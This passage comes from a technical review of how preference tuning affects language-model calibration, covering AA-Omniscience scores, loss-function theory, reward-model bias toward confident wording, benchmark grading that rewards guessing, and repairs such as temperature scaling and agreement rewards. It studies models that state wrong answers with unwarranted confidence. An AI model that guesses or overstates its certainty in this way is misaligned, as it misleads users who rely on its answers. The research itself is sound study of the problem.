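Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the same version. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads version 1.1 with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

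Gemini 4 Carbon leads even though Claude Fable 5.1 got about nine more questions in every hundred right, because Claude also gave wrong answers about five times as often. A reader who fully trusted every answer would be overconfident by about 7 points with Gemini 4 Carbon and 24 with Claude. Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't in the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

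Abstention hasn't risen steadily from release to release. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, at 67.2% against 65.4%, but had a higher hallucination rate, at 72.6% against 63.6%. In every hundred questions it got about two more right and two more wrong, which left its net score unchanged. Anthropic found the same pattern when it compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so similar results are expected. Claude Opus 5 also scored higher than Opus 4.8 while answering more often when it was uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

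The gains probably don't come from companies training their models on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

Developers' own reports add little about calibration. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) each have a single subsection, on performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but people flag the replies that went wrong, so error rates on them can't be carried over to ordinary questions. Such reports can also use "calibration" more loosely. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing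 when confidence is low. A model could fit that description even if its answers at 70% confidence were right only half the time.

A brief search in early December 2026 found no expected calibration error (ECE) figures on short factual questions for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, though some may exist. Fable 5.2 leads the overall index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* with a score of 65, but AA-Omniscience is only one of the nine tests in that index, so the score doesn't show how often the model guesses.

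### Why releases can't isolate preference tuning

Rising accuracy can lower calibration error without any change in confidence. In Han and colleagues' tests, o1 answered 8% of HLE questions correctly, and The Decoder reports 53% for Claude Opus 5. If both models had stated 90% confidence in every answer, overconfidence would have fallen from 82 percentage points to 37.

Accuracy depends on many things besides preference tuning. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy on AA-Omniscience is strongly related to size among open-weight models. Developers also change the training data, add reasoning and connect models to search engines. OpenAI says that some models now score close to 100% on SimpleQA. They presumably do this by searching the web, in which case their scores don't measure recall.

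Testing conditions also change. In a note in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the scores as "the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. If each score comes from whichever setting did best, two scores for the same model may describe different behavior. Some results also combine output from more than one model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, a safety mechanism sent about 8% of the tasks in the overall index to Claude Opus 4.8, and AA-Omniscience was one of the tests most affected.

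The comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest to holding knowledge constant. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience stayed at about 55%, but wrong answers fell from about 40% of the questions to 22%. A model that had learned more facts would have become more accurate, so Google probably changed how readily the model answers. That change most likely came from post-training, which suggests that post-training can reduce confident errors. The results don't show which part of post-training was responsible. Google could have used supervised examples of refusals, a reward that penalizes wrong answers or preference data that favors caution.

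None of these series includes a base model. If preference tuning makes models overconfident, the first model in each series was already affected, and the later results show only whether developers then reduced the overconfidence or made it worse.

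## Why would preference tuning make free-form answers overconfident?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one probably contributes. Next-token training tends to correct a model's miscalibration, but preference tuning does not. Training on rewards concentrates probability on the favored answers, which can make repeated answers to the same question more alike. Reward models may give higher scores to confident wording, and most benchmarks reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Some of these explanations have solid mathematical support, but almost none of the evidence comes from long answers.

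### The loss function

In pre-training and SFT, the training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this loss calibrates a model over meanings as well as single tokens, because a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss with a simple correction. Suppose that on each of many questions, a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could reduce its loss by making every wording of that answer somewhat less likely and all other answers more likely.

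The correction changes the probability of each possible reply z to

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau \cdot \mathbb{1}[B_x(z) = k^*]}$$

where B_x(z) is the meaning of z, k* is the most common meaning among the model's replies, and τ is a number that may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question. In the example, a τ of −0.44 lowers the confidence from 70% to 60%. The loss then rises by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the model's usual answer is right and falls by 0.288 on the other 40%, for an average fall of 0.023.

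For a very small τ, the average loss changes by τ times the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a small step in the right direction reduces the loss whenever the gap isn't zero. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind reduces its loss. They also prove a version for models that are only close to calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a simpler argument of the same type, using one scaling factor for all statements that the model gives more than a certain probability.

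Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training will find the correction, because pre-training shouldn't leave easy improvements unused. The theorem doesn't prove this, but an earlier theorem they cite partly supports it. Roughly, if a small network can express a correction, then training a slightly larger network to the lowest possible loss leaves nothing to gain from that correction. Nobody has proved this for the way developers train language models.

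It also isn't obvious that the correction is easy, because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Canberra" less likely, it has to adjust its very first word, which may come before the name of any city. The correction multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where g is the chance that the reply will end up with the most common meaning if the model writes that token. If the most common answer is Canberra, with a confidence of 70%, the factor is 0.64 for "Canberra" (g = 1), 1 for "Sydney" (g = 0) and about 0.75 for "It's" (g = 0.7). Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities if it has access to g. The model therefore has to be able to predict its own answer before writing it, but it doesn't need to know the right answer. This proof shows that a network could represent the correction, and it leaves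 open whether training would find it.

They tested the condition on base models from the Qwen2.5 family by training a small add-on to immediately state the answer the model would eventually give to a GSM8K problem. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. When models reasoned step by step, their final answers were hard to predict and their calibration was poor. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, but it supports the part of the theory that would otherwise be hardest to check.

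Preference tuning minimizes a different loss, so correcting a model's miscalibration may not reduce that loss. This explains how calibration can get worse, but the theory doesn't imply that it must, or that the error will be towards overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues say explicitly that their theory allows for well-calibrated models trained with RLHF or DPO.

The theory also doesn't fully account for the effects of SFT, which should be fairly safe because it uses next-token prediction. That fits the results for Zephyr but not those for Olmo 2, where SFT did most of the harm to token confidence. This may be because the theory concerns the loss on new examples of the same kind as the training data. SFT datasets are small, and a model that goes through one several times can keep improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. Nakkiran and colleagues blame such overtraining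 for the overconfidence of some image classifiers. Overtraining would also explain why calibration got worse with extra passes through the Alpaca data in the older study of training stages.

### What happens when a reward replaces the loss?

*Know When You're Wrong* draws a similar contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning, but informally, without a proof. It argues that SFT's next-token training brings a model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns more reward than average, however small the advantage.

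The difference is easiest to see when a model has to judge its own answer. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right, and the model says "yes, it is correct" with probability q. The average next-token loss is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q equals p. If the model instead gets one point for a correct verdict, its expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

which is highest at q = 1 when p is above 0.5 and at q = 0 when p is below 0.5. A model that rates its answer 60% likely to be right should therefore say "yes" 60% of the time to minimize the loss, but every time to maximize the reward.

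The paper's experiment shows roughly this pattern. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, one each with SFT, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and DPO. They asked each model whether its own answers were correct and took the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The TriviaQA results are below, with average confidence calculated from the paper's binned results.

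| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 54.2% | 72% | 0.255 |
| After SFT | 52.5% | 54% | 0.050 |
| After GRPO | 54.4% | 50% | 0.191 |
| After DPO | 53.3% | 53% | 0.172 |

GRPO left the model slightly underconfident on average, but its confidence scores were far too extreme. The lowest-scoring 40% of answers got almost no confidence, although 19% of them were right. The highest-scoring 40% got nearly 100%, although only 89% were right. Reward training can therefore make a model underconfident on some answers and overconfident on others, and these errors can partly cancel out in the average.

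The paper says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but average ECE across all seven tests fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO. It attributes the fall to better accuracy, but ECE also fell on TriviaQA, where accuracy hardly changed. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what GRPO or DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

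The SFT result, an average ECE of 0.034, is also less general than it looks, because all three runs included examples of the model's own answers labeled right or wrong, which ordinary SFT data doesn't contain. The GRPO run rewarded correct answers and the DPO run compared the model's free-text answers with an empty reply, so neither closely resembles training on people's preferences.

### How rewards sharpen a model's answers

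The formula for the ideal result of RLHF helps explain why the error is usually towards overconfidence. For two answers a and b, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, a ratio of 1.5. If the reward for Canberra is higher by 1 and β (the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model) is 0.5, tuning multiplies that ratio by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises it to about 11. The model now answers Canberra about 92% of the time, although it has learned nothing new about Australia.

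Whether this makes the model overconfident depends on what the reward favors. Suppose the model answers many such questions and is well calibrated before tuning, so its 60% answer is right on 60% of them and its 40% answer is right on the rest. The table shows the result of tuning with the same reward gap and β.

| Answer that the reward favors | Average confidence | Accuracy of the most common answer | Confidence minus accuracy |
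|---|---|---|---|
| The one the model already gave more often | 92% | 60% | +32 points |
| Either one, at random | 87% | 50% | +37 points |
| The right one | 88% | 100% | −12 points |

If the reward always favors the right answer, the model ends up underconfident. The tuned model is calibrated on average only if the reward favors the right answer on about 88% of the questions. That rate may be realistic for arithmetic, but it is less likely when raters judge obscure facts by how plausible they sound.

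The size of the effect depends on the reward gap divided by β. Under the usual loss for reward models, a gap of 0.41 means 60% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer. With β at 0.1, even this mild preference multiplies the ratio by 58 and turns a 60/40 split into 99/1. A β this low isn't unusual; *Know When You're Wrong* used 0.05 in its DPO run.

Real models don't usually reach this ideal result. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, for instance, ran PPO for a single pass through 20,480 prompts. The formula shows where training is heading, so we can't use it to predict how overconfident a particular chat model will be.

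The formula also applies to whole replies, whereas sampling confidence depends on meanings. Adding up the wordings of each meaning k gives

$$\pi^*(k \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(k \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y \text{ means } k\right]$$

If raters care only about tone and format, and replies about Canberra and Sydney are equally polite and tidy, the last factor is the same for both. Sampling confidence then stays at 60%, even if token confidence rises. Sharpening makes sampling confidence too high only if the reward also differs between meanings, for reasons that don't track the truth well enough. To test this directly, researchers could take different answers to the same question, word them identically except for the answer itself, and check whether a reward model scores the base model's most frequent answers higher.

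### Less variety between samples

If tuning sharpens a model's answers, repeated samples should become more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, taking ten samples per question. All ten answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions for the tuned model and 1.0% for the base model. Sampling confidence is always 1 on such questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5 by construction.

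But Liu formed these groups by how much the answers' wording overlapped, not by their meaning, and cut every answer off at 40 tokens. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, which probably reflects varied phrasing more than differences in meaning.

Other ways of grouping give very different figures. Using classifiers that check whether two answers imply each other, Liu found that the tuned model gave a single meaning on only 6% to 9% of the same 200 questions. Using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, Liu found 79% on a larger set of 790 questions. For the tuned Mistral 7B, the figure was 1% by wording and 78% by embeddings, though the embedding test covered only 50 questions. The numbers of groups per question from two embedding models were also almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu takes this as independent confirmation,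 since both showed little variety overall. It seems more likely that at least one of them measured meaning poorly.

The contrast between base and tuned models shrinks in longer answers. When Liu raised the limit for tuned Qwen3 from 40 tokens to 200, the share of 50 questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% to 8%, while the base model stayed at about 0%. Part of that drop occurs because long texts overlap less even when they agree. Liu's abstract reports a larger gap at 200 tokens, 33.5% against 0%, but the 33.5% comes from Mistral and from grouping by embeddings, so it isn't comparable with the 8%.

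Liu also tested the Zephyr and Tulu 3 model series at successive stages of training, again grouping the answers by wording. Zephyr's training ends with DPO, while Tulu 3's ends with DPO followed by RLVR, which rewards verifiably correct answers.

| Stage | Zephyr, questions with a single group | Zephyr, average groups | Tulu 3, questions with a single group | Tulu 3, average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
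| Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After the last stage | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The evidence is thin for Liu's conclusion that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse. In Zephyr, SFT and DPO reduced the average number of groups by almost the same amount, and the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight. In Tulu 3, variety recovered slightly after the last stage, so preference tuning doesn't have to make answers uniform. The much larger change in Qwen3 could come from any part of its training, because its developers haven't released an SFT-only version.

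Even a real loss of variety doesn't always make a model overconfident. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one tuned model said in all ten samples that they pass through harmlessly. That answer is correct, and a perfect model would also give it every time. The loss of variety harms calibration only if the model also becomes more uniform on questions it gets wrong, which a count of groups doesn't measure. TruthfulQA is also an awkward test for this harm, since even base models may be miscalibrated on its questions.

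Tuned answers could also be more alike because each one covers more of the possible answers. Suppose some of a base model's samples say that Paul Revere shouted "The British are coming!", the popular version, and others say "The Regulars are coming out", the historians' version. A tuned model might mention both in every reply. Its samples would all mean the same thing, but a reader would learn more about the uncertainty from one of them than from any single base answer. A tuned Mistral model in Liu's tests instead gave some answers with one version and some with the other. But a long answer can more easily include both, so similarity between long answers is weaker evidence of overconfidence than similarity between short ones.

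### Reward models that favor confidence

A reward model may also favor replies that sound sure. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested this with pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The researchers added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in stated confidence, with one at 7 to 10 and the other at 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even for the worse answers.

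If developers tune a model against such rewards, it can learn to state high confidence whether or not it is right. However, ordinary preference data rarely includes requests for a confidence score, so this bias has few chances to affect training. To test its effect, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B twice using PPO and the same reward model, once with standard prompts and once with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. When answering directly, the model trained with the added requests had a higher ECE on five of the six test sets. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, for example, its ECE was 0.548, compared with 0.425 for the model trained without them.

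This is good evidence that a biased reward can cause overconfidence in stated scores, but little evidence about token or sampling confidence, which the study didn't measure. Zhou and colleagues found that a public reward model gives hedged replies low scores. Together, these findings make it plausible that a biased reward can also make ordinary wording overconfident.

The results for open-ended questions are less clear. Only two of the test sets let the model write its own answer, GSM8K and Object Counting (which asks how many objects a question mentions), and in both the answer is a number. The table compares the models before and after standard PPO. The last column is the sum of ECE and accuracy, which equals the average stated confidence if the models erred only towards overconfidence.

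| Model and test | ECE, SFT → PPO | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | Implied confidence, SFT → PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K, direct | 0.861 → 0.884 | 12.2% → 11.0% | 98.3% → 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K, reasoning | 0.437 → 0.257 | 54.8% → 73.9% | 98.5% → 99.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, Object Counting, direct | 0.505 → 0.508 | 48.3% → 49.1% | 98.8% → 99.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, Object Counting, reasoning | 0.455 → 0.365 | 54.0% → 63.4% | 99.5% → 99.9% |
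| Mistral 7B, GSM8K, direct | 0.863 → 0.868 | 9.0% → 9.7% | 95.3% → 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K, reasoning | 0.412 → 0.415 | 57.9% → 58.0% | 99.1% → 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Object Counting, direct | 0.508 → 0.501 | 49.1% → 49.9% | 99.9% → 100.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Object Counting, reasoning | 0.486 → 0.460 | 51.2% → 54.0% | 99.8% → 100.0% |

ECE rose in four of the eight comparisons. It fell in the other four, mostly because accuracy improved. Implied confidence rose in all eight, as the theory of a biased reward would predict, but by at most 1.2 points. The models already stated almost complete confidence after SFT, so PPO had hardly any room to raise it, and the reward model can't have caused the overconfidence that was there before PPO began.

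The researchers also changed the reward itself. One of their methods, PPO-C, scores each answer without its confidence line and then adjusts that score:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where r̂ is the score, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. High confidence now pays off only for answers that score above average. For Llama 3 with reasoning on GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.257 with standard PPO to 0.155. AUROC rose only from 0.523 to 0.558, so the new reward mostly made the model less confident in general and did little to help it spot its own errors.

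### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* focuses on the benchmarks developers want their models to do well on, rather than on the reward model. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Developers who tune their models for such benchmarks may teach them to guess.

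"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that base models must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to reply "sometime in autumn" or to admit that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading favors guessing a specific date.

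The same grading can also reward giving the same answer every time. If a model's best estimate is 60% for Canberra and 40% for Sydney, and it answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always says Canberra, it will be right 60% of the time. So even when the grader never makes a mistake, a reward for accuracy alone pushes sampling confidence to 100% while the model's real chance of being right stays at 60%.

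Guessing is different from overconfidence. A model can guess constantly and still be well calibrated if its answers vary enough, or if it gives low percentages when asked how confident it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model should have abstained, but its confidence on this question, measured by repeated sampling, would be appropriately low.

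The argument also doesn't single out preference tuning. Raters could prefer an honest "I don't know" to a wrong date, and the paper notes that RLHF and DPO can reduce some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Its main evidence is that the incentive exists, which doesn't show how much any developer responded to it. Some recent models decline to answer far more often on AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers. We would expect this if grading matters, but developers changed many other things between those releases.

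### Which causes should matter more in long answers?

Confident wording and guessing should matter more in a biography than in a one-line answer, while some of the other causes should matter less. A biography gives a model dozens of chances to hedge or abstain instead of one. A rater can easily look up the capital of Australia but is unlikely to check forty claims about a little-known chemist, so invented details may earn credit for completeness. The error counts in *FLAME* and in the experiments by Kang and colleagues are consistent with this, but neither study measured the model's confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* ran its tuned models on two tests of general chat ability, but only to check the quality of their replies.

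Sharpening should have less effect on single facts in long answers, because the whole text gets one reward. Suppose that in a biography of Mara Lindqvist, the invented chemist, giving one birth year rather than another raises the reward by only 0.05. With β at 0.5, a 60/40 split between the two years becomes 62/38, a much smaller change than the jump to 92/8 in the short answer. Features that affect the whole reward, such as length, structure and choice of topics, will change much more. A model could therefore write about the same topics every time, which would raise the support share of its claims, without becoming more confident in the facts themselves.

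The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues applies to any way of grouping answers, so we could group biographies only by the birth year they give. A base model can probably predict before it starts writing which birth years it might give, so it should be fairly well calibrated on them. It is much less likely to predict a detail in the fourth paragraph, because that depends on what it has written by then. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect good calibration on incidental details even before preference tuning, so tuning may have less calibration to damage there. Their experiments didn't include biographies, so they didn't test this.

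Liu's tests of variety come closest to covering long answers, but even with the 200-token limit the answers averaged only 115 words, and Liu grouped them by comparing whole texts. Two answers can agree on nine facts and disagree on the tenth, and whether they count as the same depends on the threshold used for grouping. For a biography, we would need to know whether preference tuning makes a model repeat the same wrong birth year more often, and we can't learn that by comparing whole texts.

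## Is the model's information about its own uncertainty lost or only misreported?

On short factual questions, tuned models seem to keep most of their information about which answers are doubtful but report it on the wrong scale. Adjusting a single number can largely restore the calibration of their token confidence, which then predicts their errors about as well as the base model's does. For long answers, the evidence also favors misreporting, but less strongly. Most fixes for long answers retrain the model on judgments about what is true, which could teach it something new, and no study of these fixes compares the resulting confidence with the same model's confidence before preference tuning.

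A lower ECE alone doesn't show that the information survived, because a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy would bring the ECE to zero. The corrected confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones, which the Brier score and AUROC can detect.

### Correcting the confidence in short answers

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It replaces the probability p(k) of each possible token k with

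$$p_T(k) = \frac{p(k)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

A researcher chooses the temperature T using answers already marked right or wrong. Values of T above 1 move the probabilities closer together. If a model gives "Sydney" 90% and "Canberra" 10%, a T of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%.

Tan and colleagues developed a repair that doesn't need marked answers. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a long list of numbers, its final state, which its output layer turns into probabilities. The method learns to convert the tuned model's final states into the base model's:

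1. The tuned model answers up to 10,000 training questions.
2. Both models process the same questions and answers, and the researchers record the two final states before each token of the answer.
3. They fit a matrix W and a list of numbers b so that W times the tuned state, plus b, is as close as possible to the base state.
4. For a new answer, they convert the tuned model's states in this way, pass them through the base model's output layer, and average the resulting probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

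The base model doesn't have to process the new answer, so any information about a particular question must come from the tuned model's state.

The table gives the ECE and Brier score on TriviaQA. The third column, calculated from the published figures, shows what subtracting the same amount from every confidence would do.

| Tuned model | Own confidence | Own confidence minus its average excess (Brier only) | After temperature scaling | After projection | Base model's confidence in the same answers |
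|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.179 | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.039 / 0.185 | 0.031 / 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 / 0.312 | 0.196 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.139 / 0.192 | 0.112 / 0.179 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.212 / 0.247 | 0.202 | 0.029 / 0.194 | 0.031 / 0.197 | 0.027 / 0.195 |

The projection removes most of the calibration error in all three models. It also works for larger models, reducing the ECE of Qwen2.5 72B from 0.209 to 0.050. Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in tuning.

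The Brier scores support a stronger conclusion. If a model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by δ, subtracting δ from every confidence lowers the Brier score by exactly δ²:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat p_i - \delta - y_i)^2 = \text{BS} - \delta^2$$

The third column assumes that the models err only towards overconfidence, so δ equals the ECE. This crude subtraction does about as well as the projection. After temperature scaling, the tuned models' own probabilities have Brier scores close to or slightly below those of their base models. So on TriviaQA, tuning seems to have raised the models' confidence without destroying much of the information it contained about individual answers.

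Both repairs can warn a user that an answer may be wrong, but neither can correct it. Temperature scaling keeps the tokens in the same order, so "Sydney" remains more likely than "Canberra" at any temperature. The projection changes only the confidence score, and the model still generates its answer from its original states.

The repairs also work less well on harder questions. On Natural Questions, the projection still leaves ECEs of 0.25 to 0.34, because it imitates base models that are also overconfident there by this measure. Temperature scaling does much better, at 0.05 to 0.13, but only because the researchers fitted it to marked answers from that dataset. When they fitted Llama's temperature on one dataset and used it on another, its ECE was 0.089 higher on average, whereas the projection did equally well on new datasets. A single temperature can correct the average confidence for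 one level of difficulty, but the tuned model's confidence doesn't fall enough when the questions get harder.

Two other results are weaker evidence than they look. Tan and colleagues found that a model that answers only above a fixed confidence threshold is more accurate when it uses projected confidence. But lower confidence scores mean fewer answers pass the threshold, so accuracy could rise even if the ranking of answers stayed the same. They also tried a more complex, nonlinear projection, which gave Qwen an ECE of 0.050 on TriviaQA, less than half of the base model's. A method meant to copy the base model shouldn't beat it by that much, so some of the gain probably came from errors in the copying that happened to lower confidence.

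### Training answers to agree only when they are right

Rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives all of them with 100% sampling confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, change the answers themselves. For each training question, the model writes eight answers, and answer j earns

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\,\bigl[\,Q_j\,\hat p_j + (1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\,\bigr]$$

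where Q_j is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, p̂_j is the share of the other seven answers that mean the same, and λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Right answers earn more when they agree with the rest, and wrong answers earn more when they don't.

Suppose λ is 1 and five of the eight answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne. Each Canberra answer gets a reward of 1.57, each Sydney answer 0.86 and the Melbourne answer 1. The model learns to say Canberra more often and to spread its remaining errors over more cities. But if all eight answers are Sydney, they all get a reward of zero. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers only within a group, so the model learns nothing directly from the confident errors that most need correcting.

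The researchers trained three instruct models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on that dataset and three others. They compared the method with training for correctness alone and with two methods that train stated confidence, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt. Each cell shows ECE and AUROC averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR | Rewarding Doubt | Agreement reward |
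|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.108 / 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.111 / 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.743 | 0.206 / 0.748 | 0.184 / 0.675 | 0.133 / 0.802 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

The agreement reward has the best averages for every model, and its average accuracy is within two percentage points of correctness-only training. The comparison with stated confidence isn't entirely even, because the agreement method measures confidence from 16 sampled answers and stated confidence comes from one. For Llama on TriviaQA, which it wasn't trained on, AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.898 while accuracy stayed at about 67%. To vary its wrong answers across samples on new questions, the model must have some internal signal that its answer is likely to be wrong, even if its earlier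 samples didn't fully show it.

An extra test by Yu and colleagues suggests that calibration alone doesn't require retraining. They fitted a classifier to predict correctness from how similar the sampled answers were. With the original instruct models, it reached an average ECE of 0.029 for Llama, 0.039 for Mistral and 0.115 for Qwen. AUROC for these models was only 0.66 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.82 after training with the agreement reward. This again suggests that much of the miscalibration comes from how confidence is scaled, but retraining also made the samples more informative about which answers were wrong.

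### Teaching a model to state its doubts in long answers

A paragraph needs a confidence for each claim, and the reader has to be able to see it. Band and colleagues published an early method in 2024. They started with the base model Llama 2 7B and turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph. Training had two steps:

1. The base model wrote several paragraphs for each request. Another language model merged them into one, expressing confidence according to how often each claim appeared, as in "I estimate a 30% chance". The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs.
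2. Llama then wrote new paragraphs, and a reader model used each one to forecast the answer to the original question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. Over many questions, this reward is highest when the forecasts match the true frequencies.

Another version was trained on the same questions but rewarded only for including the right answer. This is the clearest comparison between training for factuality alone and training for calibration as well. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE, with a language model as the reader.

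| Version of Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | Science exam questions (SciQ) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 52.3% / 0.477 | 51.5% / 0.485 | 35.3% / 0.647 | 36.3% / 0.637 |
| Trained for factuality only | 63.3% / 0.367 | 56.1% / 0.439 | 38.0% / 0.620 | 39.9% / 0.601 |
| Calibration training, step 1 | 61.0% / 0.166 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 44.5% / 0.301 |
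| Calibration training, both steps | 64.7% / 0.108 | 56.9% / 0.213 | 38.9% / 0.342 | 46.8% / 0.266 |

In the first two rows, ECE is almost exactly one minus accuracy. Readers treated nearly every claim as certain, so factuality training lowered the ECE only by removing errors. Calibration training lowered it much further at similar or better accuracy. Results with human readers on TriviaQA were nearly the same, with an ECE of 0.404 after factuality training and 0.116 after calibration training.

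Calibration carried over poorly to new topics. Assuming its calibration errors were all towards overconfidence, the calibrated model's average confidence was between 73% and 78% on all four tests, although its accuracy ranged from 39% to 65%. It had learned a level of confidence that suited trivia and hardly lowered it further for biomedicine.

Because this training began with a base model, it doesn't show that a preference-tuned model can regain calibration. A side experiment with GPT-4 is more relevant. GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.192 when its prompt contained eight ordinary example paragraphs and 0.119 when the eight examples expressed confidence, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. Asking for probabilities without examples gave an ECE of 0.212. GPT-4 could therefore express useful doubt in a paragraph without further training, but it needed examples of how to do so.

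Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, worked with chat models from the start and taught them to put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. GPT-4o first checked each sentence of the models' answers against Wikipedia or search results. After a round of SFT on answers tagged with the correct scores, the researchers tried two kinds of further training. For DPO, they paired each correctly scored answer with a copy that had the same sentences but random wrong scores. For GRPO, the model wrote and scored new answers, and a sentence with factuality f and stated confidence c earned a reward that increases with

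$$f \log c + (1-f)\log(1-c)$$

This is highest when c equals f, and it falls steeply when the model is confidently wrong.

The table shows how well Llama 3 8B Instruct scored the sentences of fixed biographies after training on topics from WildHallu. ECE-M is the version of ECE for graded correctness. The rank correlation measures how well the scores order sentences by factuality (0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly).

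| Source of confidence | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
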